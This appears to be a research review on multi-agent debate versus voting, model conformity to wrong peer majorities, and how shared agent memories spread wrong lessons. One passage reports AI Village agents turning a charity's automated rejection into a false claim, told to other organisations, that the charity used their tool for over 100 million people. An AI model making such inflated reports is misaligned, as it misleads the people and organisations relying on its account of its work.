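The claim that debate makes language models more accurate goes back to Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. In one of their examples, a cube has a positive integer on each face, and each corner carries the product of the three faces that meet there. The corner numbers add up to 1,001, and the question is what the six face numbers add up to. Three copies of ChatGPT debated it in two rounds:

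1. Each agent answered alone. They chose 18, 1,001 and 31.
2. Each agent read the other two responses and answered again. All three chose 31.

The correct answer is 31. The corner numbers add up to the product of three sums, one for each pair of opposite faces. The only way to write 1,001 as a product of three whole numbers above 1 is 7 × 11 × 13, which add up to 31. A vote after the first round would have been a three-way tie, so counting answers could not have settled the question as the exchange did. Debates can run for more rounds, and a majority vote usually settles any remaining disagreement.

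Du and colleagues found that three agents debating for two rounds answered 81.8% of arithmetic problems correctly, compared with 67.0% for one agent and 69.0% for a vote among agents that did not debate. On school mathematics problems, debate scored 85.0%, one agent 77.0% and voting 81.0%, though debate's lead over voting was about as large as the uncertainty. In some cases, every agent started with a wrong answer and the group ended with the right one. However, the debating agents wrote at least twice as many responses as the voting agents, so some of the gain may come from having a second try.

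### Why a vote may do as well

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to expect little from debate. In its model, each agent has a weight for every possible answer and picks each answer with probability proportional to that answer's weight. After each round, the agent adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave that answer, including itself.

Suppose three agents each start with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. After one round, each agent's weights add up to 8.

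| Right answers in the first round | Probability | Each agent's chance of being right next time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 6/8 = 75% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 5/8 = 62.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 4/8 = 50% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 3/8 = 37.5% |

The probability-weighted average of the last column is again 60%. Mathematicians call such a quantity a *martingale*, meaning its expected next value always equals its current value. A particular debate may go well or badly, but the gains and losses cancel on average, however many rounds it runs.

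A vote on the first-round answers would be right 64.8% of the time. A vote after the exchange would be right 64.2% of the time, because the agents have seen the same answers and are more likely to err together. Adding agents makes the first vote more reliable, provided that they err independently and each is more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one.

The theorem assumes that an agent's peers are, on average, as likely to be right as the agent itself. It also assumes that agents only count answers, so a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one. Defenders of debate would reject the second assumption, because they expect a correct argument to survive scrutiny better than a flawed one. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether debate helps in practice, but it shows that debate can raise agents' average accuracy only if right answers are more persuasive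 than wrong ones.

Choi and colleagues compared debate and voting among five agents on seven benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy for two small open-weight models.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Debate beat a single agent in most of these comparisons but never beat the vote, and longer debates did worse. Qwen's gap between voting and debate comes almost entirely from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and two-round debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks, Qwen's debates and votes were about equally accurate (73.4% and 73.2%), while voting still led by 2.5 points with Llama. Du and colleagues, however, found a large advantage for debate on arithmetic, so a result with one model may not hold for another.

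Voting and debate also scored nearly the same when the agents used a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. Debate did slightly better on medical exam questions when the agents had different roles, such as doctor and psychologist (84.2% versus 82.4% for voting).

### How agents respond to a wrong majority

*Conformity* means giving up one's own answer for a group's because the group holds it, not because the group's reasons are convincing. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same, obviously wrong answer. People went along with the actors about 32% of the time. When one actor gave the right answer, the rate fell to about 5.5%.

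Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, adapted this design for language models in a benchmark called BenchForm. It has 3,299 multiple-choice questions, mostly on reasoning. Each model answered alone and also after six scripted peers, in four conditions:

- **Correct guidance:** the peers give the right answer.
- **Wrong guidance:** the peers all give the same wrong answer.
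- **Trust:** the peers answer several earlier questions correctly, then give a wrong answer.
- **Doubt:** the peers answer several earlier questions wrongly, then give the right answer.

When given wrong guidance, the largest model in each of five families missed between 10% and 40% of the questions it had answered correctly alone. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would do.

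The doubt condition is closer to learning from a peer's visible mistakes. Llama 3 70B missed 70% of the questions it had answered correctly alone, even though all six peers now gave the right answer. It had apparently learned to reject whatever these peers said. An agent that sees a peer fail may therefore learn to distrust the peer too broadly.

Weng and colleagues also varied the size of the majority from three to six, with the remaining peers giving a different answer. In the doubt condition, Llama 3 70B's error rate fell from 70% to 33% when the majority shrank from six to three. But in the trust condition, Qwen2 72B's error rate rose from about 30% to 40% when one of six peers gave the correct answer and the rest gave a wrong one. In Asch's experiment, one correct peer had helped people.

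*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) found the same problem in smaller models. The study tested twelve open-weight models, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, on questions that each model had answered correctly alone. The model then saw answers from seven scripted peers, without reasons, and answered again. When all seven gave the same wrong answer, models switched to it 13.3% of the time on average, or 6.7% if they had to reason before answering.

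The next table shows how often models switched when some of the seven peers were allies, meaning they gave the right answer. These models answered without reasoning first.

| Allies | Up to 4 billion parameters | 7 to 14 billion | 27 billion or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| 1 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

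The largest models yielded less with each additional ally. Smaller models hardly responded to one or two allies, and mostly kept the wrong answer until the allies were at or near a majority. They behaved as if they were counting votes more than weighing evidence. The smallest group has only two models, but the six in the middle group followed a similar pattern.

Soffer and colleagues also tested whether it mattered who the peers appeared to be. They labelled the scripted peers as members of the model's own family, such as Llama or Qwen, but not as copies of the same model. Models adopted a wrong answer from these peers 16.4% of the time, compared with 13.3% when the peers had no label. This increase was not statistically significant, although the rate rose for 10 of the 12 models. When the peers were labelled as GPT models, the rate fell significantly, to 6.9%.

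Models of the same family are at least as likely to share errors as models of different families, so their agreement deserves no extra weight. Labelling peers by model family can make a correction backfire. When a wrong majority was labelled as the model's own family, adding one correct peer labelled as GPT raised the error rate from 16.4% to 21.6%. Most label effects disappeared when the models reasoned before answering.

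### Why agents change their answers

An agent may switch to a peer's answer to conform, because a good argument convinced it, or simply because someone asked again. Hao, Wu and colleagues designed an experiment to separate these explanations in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026).

Five GPT-4o agents each answered 4,900 exam questions alone. The researchers then selected 1,040 questions on which the agents disagreed, giving 5,200 agent-question pairs. Each agent answered these questions again in three separate conditions, starting from its original answer each time: without seeing its peers' answers, after seeing their answers, and after seeing their answers with reasons.

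If an agent changed its answer without seeing any peer responses, the researchers attributed the change to instability. If it kept its answer in that case but adopted a peer's answer after seeing only the peers' answers, they counted this as conformity. If it changed only after also seeing the peers' reasons, they attributed the change to those reasons.

| Explanation | Cases | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to another wrong answer |
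|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instability | 1,923 | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Conformity | 960 | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Peers' reasons | 487 | 146 | 166 | 175 |

In another 1,687 cases the agent never changed its answer, and 143 fit none of these patterns. Instability was the largest category, so a study that only compared answers before and after a debate would attribute to peers many changes that would have happened anyway. Instability also varies greatly between models. On the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers without seeing peers, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

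The categories describe patterns of answers but don't show why an agent gave them. An agent that follows several peers may be treating their answers as evidence, which is often sensible. Some cases are also in the wrong row by chance, because models do not always give the same answer to the same prompt.

Debate made the group no more accurate than having each agent reconsider alone. Across all 4,900 questions, a vote on the agents' first answers was right 76.2% of the time. Reconsidering alone and debate, in which agents read their peers' full reasoning, both raised this to 77.35%, but debate used 57% more tokens. On 107 questions, the group was right only after debate, and on another 107 it was right only after reconsidering alone.

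Reasons can make a wrong answer more persuasive. Hao and colleagues ran another test on questions where GPT-4o had already seemed easy to mislead. They presented the correct answer to each agent as its own earlier answer, then showed it one peer's wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer in 64% of cases when the peer gave no reasons and 87% when the peer gave a plausible but false argument. The rate also rose for DeepSeek-V4-Flash (20% to 37%) and Qwen3-Plus (23% to 54%). The arguments were much longer than the bare answers, so length may explain part of the effect.

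### What agents still represent after giving in

An agent that gives in to its peers may have changed only what it says. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) looked for signs of this in models' *activations*, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text.

The test questions had an unstated middle step. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model has to get from the building to Spain and from Spain to Madrid. Suppose three scripted peers all answer "Rome" and none mentions Spain. If Spain is still detectable in the model's activations when it starts to write "Rome", the model is still computing a step toward its original answer, Madrid.

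Ni and Zou used the Jacobian lens, which turns activations from a model's intermediate layers into a ranking of words the model is disposed to produce. They measured how often the middle step ranked in the top 100 and subtracted the same figure for an unrelated word. A score near 0 means no detectable trace of the middle step, and 1 would mean the middle step always ranked in the top 100 and the unrelated word never did. They repeated the test with the agent's own first answer hidden from it.

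| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Trace after giving in | Gave in, first answer hidden | Trace after giving in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

With the first answer visible, three of the four models kept a clear trace of the middle step after giving in. Agreement at the end of a debate can therefore hide some remaining disagreement, although the trace shows only that the model represents a premise of its original answer, not that it still believes that answer. The trace also appeared when the first answer was hidden, so the model can work out the middle step again from the question and need not be remembering its first answer.

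A weak trace does not show that the peers convinced the agent. When a coordinator ordered agents to state a particular answer regardless of their beliefs, the trace almost disappeared in three of the four models, even though nobody had given the agents a reason to change their minds.

Ni and Zou also artificially strengthened the middle step in the activations to test whether it could still affect the answer. This brought back the original answer in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% when they strengthened an unrelated word. Strengthening the middle step had no such effect in Gemma or Llama. In the first round of unscripted debates, votes based on the activations were less accurate than ordinary votes for all four models.

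### Which remedies work

Having agents **answer privately first** preserves independent answers that the group can vote on, and may also make agents harder to sway. In Ni and Zou's experiments, agents that could see their own first answer gave in to their peers less often than agents that hadn't answered before hearing them. The rates were 8% versus 62% for Qwen3.5-4B, 39% versus 77% for Qwen3.6-27B and 25% versus 43% for Gemma. Llama showed the opposite pattern, at 90% versus 60%. The prompts differed in other ways too, but hiding only the first answer also made both Qwen models and Gemma give in more often. A private first answer therefore seems to protect an agent best if the agent can still see it.

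Making peers anonymous would prevent family labels from affecting an agent's judgement, but removing labels has mixed effects when the majority is wrong. Soffer and colleagues found that unlabelled peers misled models slightly less often than peers labelled as the same family, but about twice as often as peers labelled GPT. They tested only wrong majorities, so their results do not show whether anonymity would make a real debate more accurate.

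Telling agents to think independently can also prevent useful corrections. Hao and colleagues predicted which agents were most likely to adopt a peer's answer and told the top 20% to think independently. Among these agents, harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points and beneficial ones by 2.1, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

A designer can also **restrict whose answers each agent reads**. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, having each agent read a smaller, fixed set of peers did not beat voting on average. In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small controller called DEAR. After each round, it compares the agents' conclusions and reasoning, chooses which peers each agent will read, and adjusts how random each agent's next response will be. The table gives average accuracy and tokens per question for Qwen3-8B on four mathematics benchmarks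 and four sets of other questions.

| Method | Mathematics | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Vote without debate | 65.2%, 4,500 tokens | 68.2%, 3,000 tokens |
| Ordinary debate | 65.3%, 33,500 tokens | 65.5%, 24,300 tokens |
| DEAR | 72.3%, 10,900 tokens | 73.7%, 7,600 tokens |

Of these remedies, this one improves most on voting, and it uses about a third as many tokens as ordinary debate. When Wu and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, accuracy fell most without the choice of peers. The controller needs training questions with known answers. It learned from one mathematics benchmark and one set of other questions, but also helped on the six benchmarks it had not trained on.

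A final option is to **decide after the debate whether to overturn the majority**. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) ran debates among three models from different companies on 1,754 questions. The final answers split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone agent was right on 175 of those (about one in four), so always siding with it would do much more harm than good.

Minority Sentinel trains a small classifier to decide when to side with the lone agent. The classifier uses 22 features of the debate, such as how often agents changed their minds and how much support each side's arguments received. It overturned 48 majorities, 39 of them correctly, which raised accuracy by 1.71 points. A judge that has the same weaknesses as the debaters can repeat their mistake. When GPT-4o read the debates and decided instead, it recovered 70 right answers but lost 94, so accuracy fell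 by 1.37 points.

The classifier worked best on school mathematics, where all 11 of its changes were correct. He et al. chose its confidence threshold separately for each benchmark, using the same questions on which they measured the gain, so the gain is probably somewhat inflated. With one threshold for all benchmarks, the best gain was 1.08 points. The classifier also missed most cases where the minority was correct, and eight of its 22 features came from GPT-4o.

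### When exchange corrects errors

Defenders of debate can reply that many of these experiments leave out the conditions that make discussion most useful. Scripted peers that give only an answer provide no reasoning to check, and copies of one model reading the same question have little new information to exchange.

Voting cannot combine information that different agents hold. In Abrahamsson and colleagues' experiment, pairs of GPT-6 Astra agents that each needed a value from the other almost always succeeded with a shared store and never without one. The agents exchanged facts without debating, but a vote between isolated agents could not have supplied the missing values.

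A peer's reasoning can also help an agent find its own mistake. In one of Du and colleagues' examples, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent guessed that there were 40 rubies and answered 225 gems. After reading a peer's solution, it correctly calculated 140 rubies but made a new mistake with the emeralds and answered 560. It reached the correct total of 595 in the next round. The agent evidently didn't just copy its peer's answer, since it first reworked the problem and got a different result.

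Hao and colleagues' data also suggest that right answers are more persuasive than wrong ones. They compared agents that started right with agents that started wrong but had at least one correct peer, and adjusted for how many peers shared each agent's first answer. When agents saw only their peers' answers, about 24% of those that started right switched to a wrong answer, while 33% of those that started wrong switched to the right one. This contradicts the assumption in Choi and colleagues' model that agents treat right and wrong answers alike.

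Adding reasons raised the two rates to 32% and 40%. Both rose by about the same amount, so the reasons made agents more likely to change their answers without making them noticeably better at telling right answers from wrong ones. About half of the agents that started wrong and kept their answer when reconsidering alone had no correct peer to learn from.

*From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (Tak, Misu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence in favor of discussion. It compares 500 human group chats with discussions among three language-model agents. The main task was a version of the Wason card puzzle, in which players decide which of several cards they must turn over to test a rule. Each agent answered alone and then joined a chat, where it could speak, change its answer or leave. Each agent's score was the share of cards it judged correctly.

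Discussion improved the average member's score for every model tested. In groups of three Qwen3-14B agents, the average rose from 0.73 to 0.85, and half of the groups finished with a higher score than their best member had at the start, compared with 18% of human groups. Unlike a vote between complete answers, discussion can also produce an answer that nobody started with. Groups improved even when no member was right at first, by 0.10 if all three agents had given the same answer and by 0.18 if all three answers differed.

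Discussion was less useful when an agent already had the right answer. When exactly one agent started with the right answer, about half of the groups ended below that agent's initial score. When all three did, the average score fell by 0.105. Tak and colleagues also found that the language-model groups followed majorities more often than people did and settled on an answer sooner. They did not compare discussion with reconsidering alone, so some of the gains may have come from reconsidering rather than from discussion.

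Discussion can therefore help most when the first answers are wrong or incomplete, but a group often cannot tell whether they are. An outside check would help, and Hao and colleagues consider debate most defensible when someone can verify the answers independently. In the library example, one agent might argue that the upgrade failed only because the tests load a different copy of the library. Its peers can settle that point by checking which copy the tests load, regardless of how many agents believed otherwise.

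## Does a lesson from one failure hold for other tasks?

Suppose a coding agent fails to install version 2.1 of a library on one machine and writes "the library does not install" in the shared log. The agent saw a single failure, but its note covers every version, every machine and every later date. Another agent that reads the note while working on a different task has to decide how much to trust it.

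Whether the lesson holds depends on what caused the failure. The next table lists four possible causes and whether a later attempt would work in each case. It assumes that the other machine has a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a working program.

| Cause of the failure | Same machine and version, next day | Another machine, same version | Another machine, newer version |
|---|---|---|---|
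| The package server was briefly down | Works | Works | Works |
| The machine has no compiler | Fails | Works | Works |
| Version 2.1 has a bug, fixed since | Fails | Fails | Works |
| The library does not support the project's programming language | Fails | Fails | Fails |

If the four causes are equally likely, the lesson has a 75% chance of holding for the first reader, 50% for the second and 25% for the third. The error message would probably have ruled out most of the causes, but the agent left it out of the log.

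### Facts about one attempt and facts about a whole project

Some agents build machine learning models by *tree search*. They write several candidate programs, then develop the promising ones along separate branches. In two such systems, AIDE and ML-Master, only the step that repairs a crashed program receives the error message, so other branches run into the same bug.

In *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026) distinguish facts that are local to a branch from facts that hold throughout a project. The installed library versions, the valid ways to call those libraries and the training time on the available processors are the same for every branch, so rediscovering them is a waste. But a new input variable that fails to improve one model may still improve a different model on another branch.

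Au and colleagues gave both systems a "debug consultant" that shares errors across branches:

1. When a program crashes, the consultant reduces the error output to a short record of the error type and the approach that caused it.
2. It adds the record to a common registry. If another program gets past the same error, it also adds the fix.
3. Before an agent writes a new program, the consultant puts the banned patterns and known fixes into its instructions. When an agent repairs a crash, it receives the records that match the error.

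In one case, the registry banned an outdated option in the modelling library LightGBM and gave the working replacement. The table shows AIDE's results on nine data-prediction competitions, using GPT-5-mini and ten runs per competition. A gold medal means a score in the top 10% of the human leaderboard.

| Measure | Without the consultant | With the consultant |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that hit a bug already seen in the same run | 46.0% | 7.8% |
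| Programs that ran without error | 54.7% | 79.0% |
| Runs that produced a valid result | 73 of 90 | 90 of 90 |
| Gold medals | 22 | 38 |

ML-Master's gold medals rose from 18 to 29. Sharing errors may not account for all of the improvement, because the consultant also abandoned any branch that timed out or produced an empty log. Au and colleagues also did not test whether withholding branch-local lessons helped, which would require comparing this registry with one that shared them too.

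In another of their experiments, a change meant to make ML-Master tune its models more thoroughly led it to write code that crashed. ML-Master's memory marked the code as buggy without passing on the reason, so the agent kept trying variants of the same broken approach.

All of AIDE's branches run in the same software environment, so a lesson like "version 2.1 does not install" would hold across the project. An agent on a different machine could only guess that it applies. A designer therefore can't permanently label lessons as local or general, because whether a lesson holds depends on what the new agent's situation shares with the original attempt.

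### Evidence that lessons transfer

Lessons can transfer between tasks, between agents, or both. In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested transfer between tasks. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded, without access to the right answer. It then extracts short strategies from successes and warnings from failures. For each new task, the agent receives the lessons from the most similar earlier tasks.

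The table gives success rates on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic websites. Synapse stores records of whole attempts, and AWM stores procedures drawn only from successful attempts.

| Model | No memory | Synapse | AWM | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 42.1% | 44.1% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 42.6% | 40.8% | 46.3% |

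ReasoningBank had the best result with every model. Unlike AWM, it uses failures, but it also writes lessons differently, so it is unclear how much the failures contributed to its lead. Each agent learned only from its own history.

*Agent KB* (Tang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) describes a store of experience that agents on different software frameworks can share, built from logs of thousands of tasks outside the test set. An agent first attempts a task. Without being told whether the attempt was right, two helper agents then look up relevant experience and give advice, and the agent tries again.

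GPT-4.1 solved 91 of GAIA's 165 tasks alone and 101 with Agent KB. The stored lessons account for about six of the ten extra tasks, since the system still solved 95 when Tang and colleagues removed the step that retrieves experience. The rest of the gain came from the second attempt and the general feedback. With raw logs in place of the distilled lessons, the system solved 96. On the 26 hardest tasks, GPT-4.1 solved nine with or without Agent KB.

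The net figure also combines gains and losses. With Agent KB, GPT-4.1 solved 25 tasks that it had failed alone, but failed 15 that it had solved alone. Some changes in each direction would have happened on any rerun, even without Agent KB.

In *Lessons Learned* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025), different models working on the same problem share lessons with each other. Three small models from two companies try to make a program run faster. After each attempt, a model explains why its version was faster, slower or wrong, or why it didn't compile, and the others can read the explanation before the next round.

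The team's programs ran 2.16 times as fast as the originals on average, compared with 2.05 times when the models shared no lessons. That difference is no larger than the variation between runs. The gain was clearer on programs that could use several processor cores at once, at 3.46 times with shared lessons and 3.01 without. GPT-4o, a much larger model, reached 1.72 and 2.93 times alone in the same two comparisons, so the team did better even without lessons.

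Liu and colleagues also tried choosing only the lessons with the highest speed-ups, which leaves out most failures. The averages fell to 2.08 and 3.20. But this version also leaves out relevant lessons from modest successes, and lessons picked at random did about as well as the full system on the multi-core programs (3.47), so the experiment doesn't show whether the failures helped.

One case shows how a team can draw too broad a lesson from a failure. The task was to speed up a discrete Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies. The original program needs about N² steps for N values. The fast Fourier transform needs about N log N, or roughly 10,000 steps instead of a million for 1,024 values. Several agents tried it but got a plus or minus sign wrong. Two of the resulting lessons described the new code as not equivalent to the original. This was true only because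 of the sign error, but the agents gave up the whole method. Instead, they stored values that the program had been recalculating, which made it 10.83 times as fast.

Liu and colleagues think the agents probably could not have written a correct fast Fourier transform anyway. If so, the lesson to avoid it saved these agents time, but a more capable agent that believed it would have missed the better method. Recording the lesson as "Two attempts failed with a sign error" would have suited both the weaker and the stronger agents.

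Another lesson from the same task was to avoid special Intel processor instructions, which did not compile because the test system did not support them. Like "the library does not install", this lesson was right for every agent on that system but could be wrong on other systems.

### When a lesson makes an agent worse

Agents with a memory sometimes fail tasks that they would solve without one. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, examined 355 such failures, from five memory systems, on tasks that the same agent had solved three times out of three without memory. A language model compared the runs and traced 52% of the failures to a lesson that the agent had followed:

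- In 70 cases the lesson was wrong.
- In 41 the lesson was valid, but the agent applied it outside its scope.
- In 45 the agent misused a valid lesson.
- In 28 the agent overlooked a better lesson in its memory.

Lee and colleagues say the wrong lessons arise because each run has only one label, success or failure. A run may contain dozens of actions, so whoever writes the lesson has to guess which one mattered. In one example, an agent had a stored rule that a household task was complete once an object sat beside a lit lamp. The run that the rule came from contradicted it, but the agent had no access to that run and failed.

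Their remedy, WikiTrace, has a model write up to three lessons from each run and link each lesson to an explanation of the run's outcome and to the full record. An agent sees all the lessons when it starts a task. It is instructed to open the linked material if a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run, and again whenever an action fails.

The table compares WikiTrace with the same lessons without links. The results are averages over eight test sets, which include household tasks, science experiments and work with apps. *Regression* is the share of attempts that fail on tasks the agent usually solves without memory.

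| Set-up | Average score | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 79.5 | 9.7% (when rerun) |
| Lessons without links | 87.0 | 6.5% |
| Lessons with links | 90.2 | 4.5% |

Agents don't always solve the same tasks from one run to the next, so even a rerun without memory failed 9.7% of the time on tasks the agent usually solved. The unlinked lessons did less harm than that figure might suggest, because they made the agent more reliable overall. Adding links cut the regression rate by a further two percentage points, a little under a third. Wrong and out-of-scope lessons caused 13 of the examined failures with links and 26 without. The comparison does not separate the effect of the links from that of the instruction to use them, because agents without links did not get that instruction.

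Existing memory systems did much worse. ReasoningBank averaged 81.7 in the same tests and scored below the agent without memory on four of the eight test sets. However, ReasoningBank normally keeps adding lessons as it works, and in these tests every system built its memory once from practice tasks, so the results don't show how well it performs in its usual mode.

WikiTrace also provides the clearest test of what lessons from failures add. For the science experiments and a set of Minecraft crafting tasks, Lee and colleagues built separate memories from successful runs, failed runs or both. Lessons from failed runs alone led to higher scores than lessons from successful runs alone, and using both worked best. But on these tasks, lessons from failures were also riskier to accept without checking. Agents that had only unlinked lessons from failures had the highest regression, at 9.3% on crafting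 and 9.4% on science. With links, these figures fell to 7.1% and 8.9%.

In one crafting task, a lesson from a failed run ruled out a procedure that another lesson recommended. The agent with links opened the successful run, saw that the procedure had worked and completed the task. The agent without links followed the warning and failed.

Agents benefited most from links to the evidence when something had gone wrong. Agents that opened the evidence because of an obstacle or a doubt scored 10.4 points higher than agents without links on the same tasks, compared with 3.7 points higher when nothing had gone wrong. Agents chose when to look, so other differences between the tasks may explain part of that gap. The whole system cost 17% more per task than using lessons without links.

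A link to the original run can show only what happened in that run. An agent that opens the record of the failed installation may find "compiler not found" and learn that the machine had no compiler. It still won't know whether version 2.1 installs on a machine that has one, because nobody tried.

### How a deleted lesson can return

A designer who discovers that a lesson is wrong can delete it, but the lesson may already have shaped other records. In Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, the term for this problem is *error reproduction*. In the library example, it could happen as follows:

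1. The memory contains the rule "the library does not install".
2. Later agents read the rule and write their own code instead of using the library. Some of their projects succeed, and none of their records contains an installation.
3. A designer finds that the rule is wrong and deletes it.
4. An agent that summarises past projects sees that the successful ones avoided the library. It writes a new rule, "avoid the library", and later agents follow it.

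According to Wang and colleagues, each time an agent writes a new rule, the chance that it reproduces and stores a bad one in this way is q × α × η. Here *q* is the chance that the records it reads include some made under a bad rule, α is the chance that the new rule is then bad too, and η is the chance that that bad rule enters the memory.

If the three figures are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, each new rule has a 0.18 chance of bringing back an error. If the figures stay fixed and the rules are independent, the chance that at least one of ten new rules does so is 1 − 0.82¹⁰, or 86%. A designer can reduce *q* by leaving out affected records, or reduce η by checking new rules before storing them, but deleting the original rule reduces neither.

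Direct evidence that errors lead to further errors is limited. Wang and colleagues marked a rule as bad if agents that retrieved it succeeded at least five percentage points less often than agents that did not. In most of the six settings, rules drawn from records made under a bad rule were more often bad, by up to 55 percentage points. But agents may retrieve certain rules mainly on hard tasks, which would make those rules look bad. The paper also does not give the number of rules in each group.

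Agents can also stop questioning a lesson after it has been summarised repeatedly. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, describes AI Village, a long-running project in which 27 agents from different companies pursue open-ended goals. Each agent updates its memory after 40 actions and shortens it when it grows too long. Within a session, agents often catch a mistake by checking their action logs, but after enough summaries only the conclusion remains, and the next agent takes it as given.

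In one case, the agents offered the charity Heifer International a tool for checking eligibility for benefits. Heifer sent back a polite and probably automated rejection, which the agents recorded as evidence that the tool was useful. By the end of the campaign, they were telling other organisations that Heifer's teams used it to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

AI Village agents also write many documents about lessons learned, then fail to read them and rediscover the same lessons. Kozobarich's account is observational, so it can't show how common these problems are, but it does show that a stale record can mislead readers long after the evidence against it has dropped out of view.

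### Writing fresh guidance for each task

Wang and colleagues' remedy, Anti-Persistence, stores what happened but not the lessons. After each task, the memory keeps the full sequence of actions and the outcome. When a new task arrives, the agent retrieves records of similar tasks and can write guidance from them, which it discards once the task is over. It has four ways to use the records:

- **None:** read the retrieved records directly.
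- **Imitation:** extract useful patterns of action from successes.
- **Strategic:** write a higher-level plan based on successes.
- **Corrective:** write warnings based on failures.

In the corrective mode, a language model reads up to five failed attempts at similar tasks and, if possible, one success for contrast. It writes warnings of the form "do not do X because Y" and can add what the successful agent did at the same point. In the library example, it might write "do not install version 2.1 before checking for a compiler" for a task on a similar machine, and no warning for a task that doesn't need the library.

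A version of the upper confidence bound rule chooses a mode for each task based on how well the modes did on similar past tasks, with a small penalty for the extra work of writing guidance. It chose the corrective mode for 14% to 29% of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark. In a test with one model on two benchmarks, choosing a mode for each task beat using any single mode throughout, and always writing warnings was not the best single mode on either benchmark.

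Wang and colleagues compared Anti-Persistence with three kinds of memory: past attempts (trajectory memory), lessons (abstraction memory) and both (joint memory). The benchmarks were ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world), WebShop (online shopping) and ScienceWorld (school science experiments). The table gives success rates on new tasks after ten rounds of learning.

| Model and benchmark | Trajectory | Abstraction | Joint | Anti-Persistence |
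|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, ALFWorld | 41.6% | 42.7% | 33.3% | 54.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout, WebShop | 45.3% | 37.3% | 35.3% | 46.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout, ScienceWorld | 20.0% | 18.9% | 7.2% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 84.4% | 84.7% | 81.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 50.7% | 38.3% | 47.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 43.8% | 34.0% | 36.3% | 52.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B, ALFWorld | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.3% | 97.3% |
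| Gemma 4 31B, WebShop | 48.0% | 45.3% | 51.3% | 53.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B, ScienceWorld | 51.7% | 46.7% | 56.3% | 54.1% |
| Average | 53.5% | 49.0% | 49.3% | 59.9% |

Anti-Persistence beat the other memories in every setting except ScienceWorld with Gemma, where joint memory led by 2.2 points. It also scored 97.3% on ALFWorld with Gemma, slightly below the 98.0% for Reflexion, a method in which an agent writes a critique of its own attempt. In some other settings its lead was small, such as one point over trajectory memory on WebShop with Llama.

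A narrower test still used guidance but varied whether the agent stored it for later tasks. Discarding it was better in all four settings, by 28.0 points with Llama on ALFWorld but only 3.3 with Qwen. This supports writing new guidance for each task, but it does not show that error reproduction was the reason, because guidance written for one task can also mislead an agent on the next. Anti-Persistence does not fully prevent error reproduction, because temporary guidance still influences the attempts stored in memory.

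In Wang and colleagues' tests, abstraction memory did worse than trajectory memory in seven of nine settings. This seems to conflict with ReasoningBank and Agent KB, where distilled lessons beat raw records. Agent KB drew its lessons from a fixed set of outside tasks, so earlier lessons could not affect the runs that later ones came from, but ReasoningBank kept learning from its own runs and still improved. The quality of the lessons probably matters as well. On WebShop, abstraction memory's success rate rose from 38.7% to 46.0% when GPT-5.5 checked each lesson before it was stored.

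All the agents in these tests learned from their own histories. Among peers, error reproduction could be harder to notice. If ten agents read "the library does not install" and all avoid the library, their records look like ten separate pieces of evidence that projects do better without it, though all ten follow from one failed installation. Peers could also help correct the error, since an agent that never read the rule might install the library and leave a record that contradicts it. A shared memory would need to note which lessons each agent had read, so that a reader can tell which records the rule influenced. Nobody has yet tested Anti-Persistence on a record shared by several agents.

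### What a record must state

A reader can judge where a lesson applies only by comparing its own situation with the one in which the failure happened. The table lists what the installation entry would need to include for this comparison.

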